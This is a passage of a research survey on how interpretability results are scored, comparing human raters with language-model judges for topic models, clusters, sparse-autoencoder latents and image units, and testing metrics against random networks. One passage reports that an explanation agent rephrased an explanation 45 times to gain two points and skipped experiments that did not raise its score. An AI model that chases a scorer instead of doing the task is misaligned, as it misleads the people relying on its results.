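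This is partly because coherence scores favour obscure topics. Rare technical words tend to occur together, which raises NPMI, but many readers don't know them. Crowdworkers said they knew the words over 90% of the time for LDA and the other neural model, but only 70% of the time for Dirichlet-VAE. One Dirichlet-VAE topic consisted of abbreviations from company reports, such as "6mo", "otc" and "qtr". It had an NPMI of 0.56 but an average rating of 1.6. An LDA topic with "city", "mayor", "state" and "governor" had an NPMI of 0.09, but it was rated 2.53 and every crowdworker found the intruder.

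The human tests were also partly at fault. An LDA topic with "bedroom", "taxes", "broker" and "kitchen" looks muddled, and only 23% of people found its intruder, but someone who knew the *New York Times* would probably have recognised the words as typical of its property listings. When Hoyle and colleagues excluded answers from people who did not know the words, Dirichlet-VAE's human scores rose substantially, but the automatic scores still overstated the differences between models.

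### Silhouettes and Twitter biographies

Coherence scores use only a topic's words, so silhouettes might do better because they use whole texts. Miller and Alexander (2024), in *Human-Interpretable Clustering of Short-Text Using Large Language Models*, compared both with human ratings. Their data were 38,639 Twitter biographies of at most 160 characters, from users who had mentioned Donald Trump over two days in September 2020. They sorted the biographies into ten clusters using each of four methods: LDA, random assignment, clustering doc2vec embeddings, and clustering MiniLM embeddings. Doc2vec was trained only on the biographies, while MiniLM is a small language model trained on a large amount of other text.

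Each of 39 reviewers saw ten common words and 20 biographies from every cluster, named the cluster if they could, and rated their confidence in the name and how well the words and biographies fitted together. They rated the MiniLM clusters highest, followed by the LDA clusters, the random ones, and finally the doc2vec clusters. One doc2vec cluster grouped biographies that used rare words, a real pattern that readers could hardly see. Doc2vec also produced nearly the same clusters from one random seed to the next, even though readers found them hard to interpret.

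Miller and Alexander then correlated each reviewer's ratings of the 40 clusters with six automatic measures, and described the agreement as "generally poor". Cluster width agreed most closely with the ratings, followed by the silhouette score, while the two coherence scores had little relation to the ratings. The correlations also varied greatly between reviewers, and some were negative.

These correlations are hard to interpret. The distances for all four groupings came from MiniLM's embedding, which gave the MiniLM clusters an advantage in width and silhouette. Reviewers also preferred those clusters, so some of the agreement may reflect only the difference between methods, which would not help anyone choose among clusters from the same method. But a single reviewer's ratings are noisy, and the scores might have agreed better with the average of all 39 reviewers.

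Readers also struggled with some of the MiniLM clusters. Most couldn't name one that Miller and Alexander call "General", even though many words were much more common in it than in the rest of the data. Clusters of biographies that used quotations or emojis were difficult too. A cluster can clearly differ from the others even when readers can't tell what its members have in common.

Human ratings need a baseline, such as random clusters. Reviewers rated the top words of random clusters fairly highly, probably because nearly everybody in the data wrote about politics, so any handful of biographies seemed to share a theme. Without that comparison, all four methods would have looked successful.

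Miller and Alexander propose replacing the reviewers with ChatGPT. They had it name every cluster 39 times and measured the share of names that contained the most common word. By this measure it did as well as the reviewers or better, and it named clusters that many reviewers had left blank. But 39 answers from one model will resemble each other more than answers from 39 people, and names that agree can still be wrong. For the emoji cluster, ChatGPT described what the emojis were about and missed that the biographies were grouped by their use of emojis.

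### A language model as the annotator

*PROXANN* tests a language model more directly by giving it the same task as people and comparing their answers. Hoyle and colleagues used 14,000 Wikipedia articles and 32,000 summaries of US Congress bills to compare LDA, CTM (a neural topic model) and BERTopic (which clusters embeddings). They sampled eight topics per model and dataset, and had judgements from at least three people for each topic after removing careless annotators. As in the human protocol described earlier, people named the category, rated how well seven new documents fitted it, and ranked those documents.

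The language model receives the same keywords and documents and writes a label. For the fit step, the program averages the five possible scores, from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability that the model gives to each. A model that puts 60% on 4 and 40% on 5 gives a fit of 4.4. For the rank step, the model compares the seven documents two at a time. It compares each of the 21 pairs in both orders, in case it is biased towards the document that comes first. A statistical model then turns the results into a single ranking. Hoyle and colleagues ran the whole procedure five times and averaged the answers.

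The first check was whether people agreed with each other, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On Wikipedia, alpha for the fit step was 0.71 for LDA, 0.55 for CTM and 0.57 for BERTopic. On the bills, it was only 0.31 to 0.37. In a pilot with six clusters built from Wikipedia's own category labels, it was 0.80 for fit and 0.86 for rank. People can evidently do the task consistently when a cluster is clear, so low agreement probably comes from an unclear topic or, for the bills, an unfamiliar subject.

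People's judgements agreed most with LDA's ordering of documents, less with CTM's and least with BERTopic's. For several BERTopic topics, people ranked the documents in roughly the reverse of the model's order. The LDA software was about 20 years old, so these results are not evidence that newer models are easier to interpret.

The larger language models came close to individual annotators. Hoyle and colleagues estimated the probability that a language model agrees with the other annotators at least as well as a randomly chosen person does. For GPT-4o mini, judging single documents, the probability was 0.56 for fit and 0.68 for rank on Wikipedia, and 0.65 and 0.71 on the bills. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, it was 0.22 and 0.36 on Wikipedia. *PROXANN* concludes that the best language models are "statistically indistinguishable from a human annotator". The significance test included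 an allowance of 0.1 in the models' favour, which the test's designers recommend for comparisons with crowdworkers.

Developers mostly use coherence scores to rank topics and models, so Hoyle and colleagues tested that as well. A topic's human score was the correlation between people's judgements of the documents and the topic model's own order. They computed the same score from the language model's judgements, and then used Kendall's tau to measure how similarly the human scores and each substitute ranked the topics:

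| Substitute | Wikipedia, fit | Wikipedia, rank | Bills, fit | Bills, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPMI | −0.15 | −0.18 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | −0.35 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| One person, compared with the others | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

NPMI had no useful relation to people's ranking of topics. It may look worse here than in the 2021 study partly because people here judged documents, whereas NPMI uses only words. The two larger language models did better than NPMI in every column, and about as well as one person. But one person's ranking is a poor predictor of other people's, especially on the bills, where the correlation was 0.09 for fit. With only 24 topics per dataset, most of these figures have a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.18, so the table doesn't show clearly which of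 the two larger models is better.

A low correlation can exaggerate disagreement because each topic has only seven test documents. In one case that Hoyle and colleagues examined, GPT-4o mini and the annotators gave nearly identical fit scores, but tau was only 0.48. A more serious limitation is that the method imitates a single annotator, so it doesn't show disagreement between people, which is one of the best signs of a bad topic.

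### Clusters of components inside a model

Interpretability researchers also cluster the parts of a network. A circuit is a set of components that together perform a task, and researchers describe it by grouping components with the same role. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) studies attention heads, which move information between tokens. In one task, a language model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified 18 attention heads in GPT-2 small that contribute to this task and sorted them into six groups.

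Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that runs experiments on each head, writes a description of the head's role, and then groups the heads by description. They also tested a simpler one-shot system, in which Claude receives a fixed set of experimental results and cannot get more.

To compute silhouettes, they measured the distance between two heads by swapping the heads' weights and recording how much the model's next-token predictions changed. Swapping two heads with the same role should make little difference. They swapped the weights that determine where each head attends, then separately those that determine what it copies. The distance is the average of the two changes, over 40 examples. It uses no text embeddings, so it can't confuse role with length or writing style.

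They compared four kinds of grouping on five circuits. The last column gives Kendall's tau between the silhouette of an automated grouping and the share of heads it assigned to the same groups as the experts:

| Circuit | Random | Experts | Agent, average | One-shot, average | Tau with expert match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
| Names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
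| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

The experts' groups scored well above random ones on every circuit, so this silhouette captures something that researchers had found by hand. Haklay and colleagues suggest using it to choose among several runs of an automated system, which is a harder test because every run produces a plausible grouping. For the names circuit in GPT-2 small, a tau of 0.74 means that, ignoring ties, ranking runs by silhouette and ranking them by how well they match the experts' groups gives the same order for about 87% of pairs. For the same task in Pythia-160M, the figure was about 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

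On the acronyms circuit, the best automated groupings reached a silhouette score of 0.30, almost twice the 0.16 for the experts' groupings. Either the system found better groups than the experts did, or the silhouette score measures something other than whether heads share a role. The circuit has only eight heads, so moving one to another group can change the score considerably.

The experts' groups are not a perfect standard either, so a grouping that disagrees with them may be right. Published work on Pythia-160M described head 2.6 as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. In the entity-tracking circuit, both automated systems also found heads that did not consistently fit the published description.

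Agreement with experts can also come from memory. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the names circuit in GPT-2 small, it listed specific heads and their published roles without running any experiments. Its results probably did not come from memory alone, since its accuracy on this circuit fell substantially when they replaced most of the experimental evidence with noise. But a published circuit is a weak test of whether an automated system can group components that nobody has studied.

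### Guessing a model's answer from a word cloud

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu et al., 2025) used people to test clusters of activations. Its method, CLVQ-VAE, assigns each word's activations in one layer to one of 400 codes and uses the codes to help reconstruct a later layer. The words in context that share a code form a cluster. The baseline was ordinary hierarchical clustering, also with 400 clusters.

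They chose 19 film reviews that a language model had classified as positive or negative, with roughly equal numbers of correct and incorrect classifications of each kind. For each review, they found the word that mattered most to the model's answer and made a word cloud from the other words in the same code or cluster. Fourteen annotators saw only the word clouds and guessed the model's answer:

| | CLVQ-VAE | Clustering |
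|---|---|---|
| Guesses that matched the model's answer | 78.2% | 54.1% |
| Agreement between annotators (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 10 | 8.4 | 6.0 |

Random guessing between the two possible answers would be right about half the time, so the clouds from ordinary clustering were nearly useless for this purpose. The 24-percentage-point gap is large, but it corresponds to fewer than five of the 19 reviews. Having 14 annotators adds less certainty than you might expect, because they nearly always gave the same answer to the same CLVQ-VAE cloud. A different sample of reviews could change the result noticeably.

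The study can't show whether an internal cluster statistic would have predicted the human result. It compared two methods on one dataset, so any statistic on which CLVQ-VAE happened to score better would seem to match the human result. Garg and colleagues do report label purity for their own codes, which is the share of a code's words that come from its most common class of review. With the language model RoBERTa, average purity on the film reviews was 0.69, compared with 0.50 for random assignment. Perplexity, a measure of how evenly the codes are used, was 139 for the 400 codes. They do not relate either figure to the annotators' success on individual word clouds.

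Purity might well predict success in this test. If a code contains words only from negative reviews, its word cloud will probably look negative, and an annotator can guess the model's answer without knowing what else the words have in common. But the same code could mix complaints about acting, plot and music, so a person asked to name a more specific concept might fail. To compare purity or silhouette scores with human understanding, researchers would need to score many codes individually and have people name them and apply the names to new examples, as *PROXANN* does for topics.

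## Do language model scores agree with human judgement of features?

Language models came close to individual annotators when both judged topics. Latents are harder to judge because their examples are short pieces of text with a few marked tokens and no keywords. In the most direct comparison, Paulo and Belrose gave language models the intruder test for latents and also took it themselves.

### The intruder test with people and models

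The latents came from four layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. Paulo and Belrose sorted each latent's activations into ten bands by strength. In each trial they drew the four firing passages from a single band, and a latent's score was the average accuracy across the bands. The first version of their paper, from July 2025, covers 56 latents. The human raters found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They scored over 80% on a third of the latents and under 30% on one in seven. In the strongest band their accuracy was 78%.

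The raters did 10 to 20 trials per latent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did 50 on the same latents. The Spearman correlation between its scores and theirs was 0.85. In the final version, published in 2026, Paulo and Belrose report 105 latents, a human accuracy of 64% and a correlation of 0.83, so nearly doubling the sample hardly changed the result. The true agreement may be somewhat higher, because with 15 trials the standard error of the raters' accuracy on a latent is about 12 percentage points, and even a perfect predictor would not reach a correlation of 1.

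Two people also judged a smaller set of 40 latents, with three to five trials each. Their scores correlated at 0.87, while Claude's correlated with one person's at 0.86 and with the other's at 0.69. A score from four trials has a standard error of about 24 points, so the two people's scores would be very unlikely to correlate this strongly unless they saw the same passages. The correlation therefore probably means that they found the same passages odd, which is slightly different from agreeing on which latents are interpretable.

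The choice of model mattered less, as long as the model was strong. Correlations with the human scores were 0.76 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.78 for QwQ 32B, 0.80 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.83 for Claude. Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.52, and its accuracy was 27%, barely above chance. The four strong models mostly correlated with each other at 0.85 or more, partly because each completed 100 trials per latent in this comparison, which makes their scores less noisy than the human ones. The models may also share tendencies that people don't have.

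People usually scored higher than the models on the same latent. Paulo and Belrose call this good news because it suggests that the models are not finding convoluted patterns that people would miss. People may also have scored higher because they could learn what a latent fires on by seeing it repeatedly, while a language model starts every trial afresh. Paulo and Belrose mixed up the order of the latents to reduce this effect, but that would not remove it completely. Either way, anyone who keeps only latents above a fixed model score will discard some that people can interpret.

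The ranking of latents is safer to use than the scores themselves. Chen similarly found that a commercial model's simulation scores were higher on Neuronpedia's stored snippets than on ordinary text for 44 of 49 latents, but that the latents ranked in a fairly similar order on both (Spearman correlation 0.73).

In a variant of the intruder test, all five passages activate the latent, but one activates it at a different strength. If a latent stood for a single thing that is either present or absent, nobody could pick out that passage. Llama 3.1 70B found a very weak example among four of the strongest 51% of the time, so it seems that many latents change meaning or become less specific at weaker activations. It found a strong example among weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Perhaps the strong example looked like the clearest case of the pattern, so the model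 chose a weak one as the intruder.

### Which automatic scores follow people

The intruder test needs a capable language model, so Paulo and Belrose also tried a method that takes less compute and compares passages by their embeddings. For each new passage, a program measures how much more similar the passage is to passages of its own kind (firing or non-firing) than to passages of the other kind. If a firing passage has an average cosine similarity of 0.6 to other firing passages and 0.4 to non-firing ones, the difference is 0.2. The latent's score is an AUROC computed from these differences.

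In the 2025 version this score correlated with the human intruder score at only 0.48. Paulo and Belrose suspected that the embedding model, which has 22 million parameters, could not tell what the marks around the tokens meant and so compared whole passages. For the final version they took a larger embedding model and fine-tuned it on marked passages from about 300 latents of another network. Here are the Pearson correlations with the human intruder score in both versions:

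| Automatic score | 2025, 56 latents | 2026, 105 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder test by a language model | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Detection | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Embedding, no fine-tuning | 0.48 | 0.42 (112 latents) |
| Embedding, fine-tuned | not tested | 0.78 |

The drop in the first row may come from a change of judge, since Claude's own correlation with people stayed at 0.83. Fuzzing relies on a written explanation, which Paulo and Belrose wanted to avoid, but in the larger sample it correlated with the human scores as strongly as a language model taking the same test as the people. Their objection to explanations seems to matter less for ranking latents than they expected.

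Detection also relies on an explanation, but its scores agreed with human judgement much less closely. A likely reason is that detection shows plain text, whereas the intruder test, fuzzing and the fine-tuned embedding model all use marked tokens. The untuned embedding model probably ignores the marks. Marks can make the intruder test too easy. For example, a latent might fire on the word "so" only in certain contexts. If four passages have "so" marked and the intruder has a random word marked, anyone can pick the intruder by looking for the odd word, without knowing which contexts make the latent fire. A language model can do the same, so some of the agreement between people and models may come from this shortcut.

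### Match rates and correlations

Newer papers often compare their language model judge with a few people and report a single figure that suggests close agreement. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to score latents from several kinds of sparse autoencoder. Three annotators repeated the task on 30 latents. For each latent, they read 15 examples, wrote a description and predicted which of 15 new texts would activate it. Their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time, but the Pearson correlation between the resulting scores averaged only 0.74 and was 0.63 for one annotator.

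These figures are compatible because the match rate is calculated over texts and the correlation over latents. Each annotator disagreed with the model on only 10 to 15 of the 450 texts. A latent's score is the share of its 15 texts that the reader got right, and the autoencoders in the study averaged about 0.92, or roughly 14 out of 15. When most latents score 13, 14 or 15, a single changed prediction can change the order of two of them.

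A high match rate doesn't mean that the predictions were right. If the 30 latents were typical, the person and the model were each wrong on about 8% of the texts. If they had made their mistakes independently, they would have matched on about 85% of the texts, so a match rate of 97.3% would mean that they mostly made the same mistakes. This could easily happen if a latent sometimes fires for reasons that its examples don't show.

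The match rate is least informative when nearly every item passes. Suppose a person and a model each decide whether 100 latents are interpretable:

| | Person says yes | Person says no |
|---|---|---|
| Model says yes | 95 | 2 |
| Model says no | 2 | 1 |

The language model and the person agree on 96 of 100 latents, but a program that always answered "yes" would agree with the person on 97. The person rejected three latents, and the model also rejected one of those. Cohen's kappa and the correlation between the two sets of answers are both only 0.31.

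*From Input to Output* avoided this problem by choosing 40 latents with a mix of low, middling and high scores. Its agent describes what activates a latent, what the latent does to the output, and how the two are connected. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scores the account of the connection from 1 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Two researchers who had worked with sparse autoencoders rated the plausibility of the same accounts without seeing the model's scores or each other's. The model's verdict agreed with one researcher's on 38 latents and with the other's on 37.

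The two researchers agreed on 37 of the 40 latents, with a kappa of 0.826, which implies that each put about 27 or 28 latents on the same side of the pass mark. A judge who always gave the more common answer would have agreed with them on 27 or 28, so 37 is a real improvement. The Spearman correlations between the model's scores and the researchers' ratings were 0.81 and 0.78, not far below the 0.87 between the researchers.

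Choosing latents with widely spread scores also makes agreement easier, because very good and very bad accounts are easy to tell apart. Most of the agent's finished accounts score well, so agreement would probably be lower on latents chosen without regard to score. A second language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rescored the accounts for the full set of 250 latents and agreed with the first model on 80.4% of the pass decisions.

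### Image networks

Image researchers have far more human data. For their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues collected over 130,000 answers to the forced-choice task and released them so that others could build automatic measures of interpretability. They had already tested sparseness as a simple measure, because units that respond to few images should have more specific triggers and might therefore be easier to understand. They found no meaningful relation between sparseness and people's success at the task.

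Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participant with DreamSim, a program that rates how similar two images look. For each of the two new images in a trial, the program subtracts the image's average similarity to the weakly activating reference set from its average similarity to the strongly activating one. Call the result Δ₊ for the strongly activating image and Δ₋ for the other. The probability of a correct choice is then

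p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5, and α sets how confident the program is. If Δ₊ is 0.3 and Δ₋ is −0.1, the difference is positive and the program favours the right answer. The machine interpretability score is the average of p over 20 trials. The only quantity that Zimmermann and colleagues fitted to human answers was α, and they used 5% of the units to do it.

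The score correlated with human accuracy at 0.80 across 767 units in nine networks. Each unit's human accuracy comes from about 30 answers, and a simulation showed that the resulting noise alone would limit even a perfect predictor to a correlation of about 0.82. These data therefore can't show whether a better metric exists. The correlation was 0.98 for averages over whole networks, because errors on single units largely cancel out.

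Zimmermann and colleagues then made predictions about units that nobody had tested. They picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each of two networks, and 236 people did the usual task. The program's average was 0.99 for the high-scoring units and about 0.6 for the low-scoring ones, and people's accuracy was close to both. The correlation across the new units was 0.85. Testing only extremes makes a high correlation easier to get, but they had calculated the scores before collecting any answers, so they couldn't have fitted the scores to the results.

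This is stronger evidence than any available for language models. It allowed Zimmermann and colleagues to score over 70 million units in 835 networks, which they estimate would have cost more than a billion dollars with human participants. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.54. But the score has the same weakness as the human task, because both test whether two images look alike, and DreamSim's makers trained it on human judgements of image similarity. Even an untrained network scored above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to colour, which a person or a program can match without learning much about the network.

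Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, asked people more directly what they saw. Their measures compare a unit's example images using embedding models such as CLIP, which places images and texts in the same space. One measure scores how clear the examples' common theme is, another how similar two units' themes are, and a third whether a unit's examples contain several unrelated themes. More than 218 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, judged the same properties, and their judgements correlated with the measures at above 0.74. Similarity scores from newer and more capable CLIP models agreed better with people's judgements.

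In another task, the workers picked the odd one out of three concepts, and the automatic measures often did better than the workers. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that computed measures can be more reliable than people, but also point out that the workers earn more by hurrying. Doing better than hurried workers is weak evidence of reliability, and the workers' answers are also a doubtful standard for the other measures.

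Raters agree more easily on which method is best. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, four people and two language models rated sets of generated images for 100 latents. All six gave the same one of three methods the highest average rating. This supports using a language model to choose between the methods, but it shows little about whether the models and the people agreed on any particular latent.

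### When experts write the explanations

The comparisons so far ask whether people and programs give similar scores. In a 2026 experiment, Parkhamchuk and Payne instead asked how well human explanations do on the automatic tests. They used latents from a late layer of Gemma 2 2B. One set of explanations came from Delphi, the software that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues released for explaining latents. Another came from an agent that could write test sentences, steer the model and check its own scores. Interpretability researchers wrote the third set, using Neuronpedia to try out prompts and steer the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all the automated explanations and also did the scoring. These are the average scores, in per cent, for 27 latents:

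| Source of explanation | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 |
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 |

Averaged over all three tests, the experts scored 14 to 16 points lower than the agent and Delphi, and they had the best explanation for only one of the 27 latents. Parkhamchuk and Payne's summary exaggerates the gap because it compares the experts' 58% on detection alone with three-test averages of 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi.

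Perhaps the experts wrote worse explanations. They were not trying to score well but following five criteria, including covering edge cases, stating clear limits and mentioning effects on the output. Some of their explanations may also have been wrong. One expert described a latent as firing on grammatical words in nonstandard uses, and this explanation scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. An uninformative explanation should score about 50%, so something about this one misled the scorer. But Parkhamchuk and Payne report that the explanation was accurate when they tested it by hand.

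The scores for another latent are hard to explain this way. Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's explanation covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", specified which word in each phrase activates the latent, and scored 59%. Any text that fits Delphi's explanation also fits the expert's, so a scorer that applied both correctly could give the expert's a lower score only because of texts that contain "thus far" or "to date" but do not activate the latent. Such texts should be rare. More likely, Claude Haiku 4.5 handled a short phrase better than a list of conditions.

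The embedding scores support the same conclusion. This test uses an embedding model to compare the explanation with the texts, so no language model has to apply the explanation as a rule. The experts were only 1.6 points behind on it. The test may be too crude to detect their mistakes, but they had clearly identified roughly the right kind of text. In other cases the score measured something the expert wasn't describing. One expert's explanation, that a latent anticipates a next token related to applications, scored 55% on detection, which tests where a latent fires. Delphi's description of the inputs scored 85.5%.

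Parkhamchuk and Payne favour a third explanation, which is that many latents fire for mixed or irregular reasons, so no short description could predict them well. They found some support for this, since the best explanation averaged 91.6% for latents that fire mostly on one particular token and 76.7% for those that fire on a wide range of tokens.

But a ceiling would limit the scores of the best explanations, and it can't explain why the experts scored so much lower than the programs on the same latents. On the latents that fire mostly on one token, where the ceiling was highest, the experts averaged 70.0% and the agent 91.6%. The ceiling might explain why the agent did no better than Delphi, though the evidence is mixed, because a simple script that tried several ways of explaining each latent and kept the best-scoring result beat both.

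The gap probably exists because the scorer does well with short, broad descriptions. The agent's behaviour fits this. It rarely used its steering tool, since learning about a latent's effects didn't improve its score, and it tried rephrasing its explanation of one latent 45 times to gain two points. Parkhamchuk and Payne also judged Delphi's explanations of 50 latents against their five criteria, and 19 failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven missed that the latent is mainly about the output, two were false and three were hard to read. However, Parkhamchuk and Payne wrote the criteria they were applying, and 27 latents with one small scorer are limited evidence. A fairer test would measure which of the three sets of explanations best helps people predict the latents.

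### What the human standard is worth

The human evidence in these comparisons is limited. Paulo and Belrose served as their own raters. The intruder test has right answers, so wishful thinking could hardly have raised their scores, but they had spent far more time with latents than most readers ever will, and other people might score lower than their 65%. Jin and colleagues recruited three people at a university, with high-school-level English. *From Input to Output* relied on two specialists. Only the image studies had many participants, most of whom did short tasks for pay.

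People may also agree that an explanation is good without agreeing on what it shows. The two researchers in *From Input to Output* gave plausibility ratings within one point of each other for 92.5% of the latents. But they agreed only 70% of the time (kappa 0.58) on whether a latent's inputs and effects involved the same concept, involved related concepts or had no clear connection.

Plausibility is therefore a weak test of understanding. "Sports" is a plausible label for the home-run latent, but it leads to wrong predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, defines a stricter measure:

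explanation utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

If people correctly predict a model's behavior on new cases 60% of the time unaided and 75% of the time with an explanation, the explanation's utility is 0.15. The survey defines a similar measure for debugging, based on how often people fix a model's errors. Both measures require a comparison group without explanations, which Nguyen and colleagues included in their study of image classifiers. Paulo and Belrose, Jin and colleagues, and *From Input to Output* had no such group in their studies of latents, so their results can't show how much an explanation helped.

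## Do the scores tell learned features from random ones?

People and language models can agree that a latent is readable even if it reflects nothing that the network learned. Researchers check for this with a null test, in which they repeat the measurement on a system that has learned nothing, such as a network with random weights. A score that measures learning should be lower for that network. If it isn't, a high score for the trained network is no evidence of learning, however closely the score matches human judgement.

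*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) tested BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random ones. A simple probe trained on the random model's activations could still distinguish positive from negative film reviews to some extent. The title refers to a similar experiment from 2009, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found points in its brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotional situations. They had tested many points without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by luck.

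An effect can be well above chance and still be no larger than in a random network. A random network turns "wonderful" and "awful" into different activations, so a probe can tell the words apart even though the network has learned nothing about praise. The probe's success shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may only have passed it on from the text.

For a fair comparison, the random network needs the same treatment as the trained one. Otherwise the trained network might do better only because the researchers tuned their method on it. *InterPLM* (2024), a study of a protein language model, shuffled the values within each set of weights and then repeated the whole procedure, including a choice among six training settings for each layer.

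Researchers can randomise the network to test whether a score depends on what the network learned, or randomise the autoencoder to test whether the score depends on what the autoencoder learned from the network's activations. A score can pass one test and fail the other.

### Readable latents in random networks

Bricken and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2023, shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer language model and training an autoencoder on the resulting activations. Many of the latents fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of computer code or other familiar kinds of text, and the researchers could not find interpretations of these that made much sense. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone would, but they judged this by eye and on one small model.

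Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether automatic scores show the same difference. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions:

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | trained | random, with the trained weights' mean and variance |
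| Fully re-randomised | random, with the trained embeddings' mean and variance | random, with the trained weights' mean and variance |
| Step 0 | as before training | as before training |
| Noise control | a new random vector each time a token occurs | trained |

A token's embedding is the vector that represents it at the network's input. In the noise control, the same token gets a different vector each time it appears, so a latent has nothing consistent to respond to.

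Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on several layers of each version and had Llama 3.1 70B explain and score 100 latents from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained network and the three random ones overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. Explained variance was often similar too. Loss recovered was uninformative, because a random network predicts the next token badly with or without the reconstruction. The scores separated trained from random networks somewhat better in the smallest models.

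The scores also changed little with the quality of the autoencoder. Heap and colleagues usually trained autoencoders with 64 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions, and 32 latents active at a time. On Pythia-1B, they also trained small ones with only twice as many latents as dimensions, and four active at a time. These had clearly worse explained variance and loss recovered, but similar auto-interpretation scores.

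Examples from the random networks show why their latents scored highly. One latent in an untrained model fired on "papers", whether the word meant abrasive papers, essays or a driver's documents. Another, in a fully re-randomised model, fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and the name of a lighting company. A person can see at once what such a latent responds to, and a scorer can predict where it fires from the token alone.

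Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that text already has a sparse structure, which a random network preserves. Suppose an activation vector is a sparse sum of directions, x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, with most of the f's equal to zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = f₁(Wd₁) + f₂(Wd₂) + …

The multiplication changes the directions but not the f's, so the result is just as sparse. If "papers" had its own direction before, it will normally still have one afterwards.

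The second explanation is that random networks make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small random network and found that autoencoders could rebuild the output from a sparser code than they needed for the input. The same happened when the input was random noise. They leave open which explanation matters more for language models.

Either way, the autoencoder might be describing the random network correctly. If the network's activations contain a direction for each token, an autoencoder that finds those directions is working correctly. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility. The first version of their paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new title shifts the criticism from autoencoders to the metrics.

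Other researchers made a similar point about the first version in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One noted that single-token latents are the easiest to score well on, so similar averages are unsurprising. That commenter had earlier found a latent that tracks position in the text and argued that a random network would not produce one. The researchers were defending autoencoders, but they also conceded that a high average score can come from latents that needed no learning.

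### Measures that do separate them

To estimate how abstract a latent is, Heap and colleagues took its strongest examples, calculated the share pᵢ of its total activation that fell on each distinct token, and computed the entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on four different tokens has an entropy of 1.39.

In the trained networks, the average entropy rose from early to late layers, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise. But entropy was also high in the noise control, where the latents fired on many tokens for no discernible reason, so high entropy alone is not evidence of learning.

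Entropy and fuzzing score were more informative together. In the random networks, latents that fired on a wider variety of tokens tended to score lower. Only the trained networks had latents that fired on many different tokens and still had explanations that predicted where they fired. Averaging the scores over all latents hides this group.

This test would still miss some learned features. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context, such as mathematical text. The token entropy of these latents would be close to 0, like that of the "papers" latent, even though the network has to use the surrounding words to distinguish the contexts. Heap and colleagues present token entropy only as a proof of concept.

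The results may also depend on the data. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A single word usually indicates something about the topic, but a single chess move does not reveal a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once. A network has to combine several moves to represent a fork, so a random network gives an autoencoder less meaningful structure to extract.

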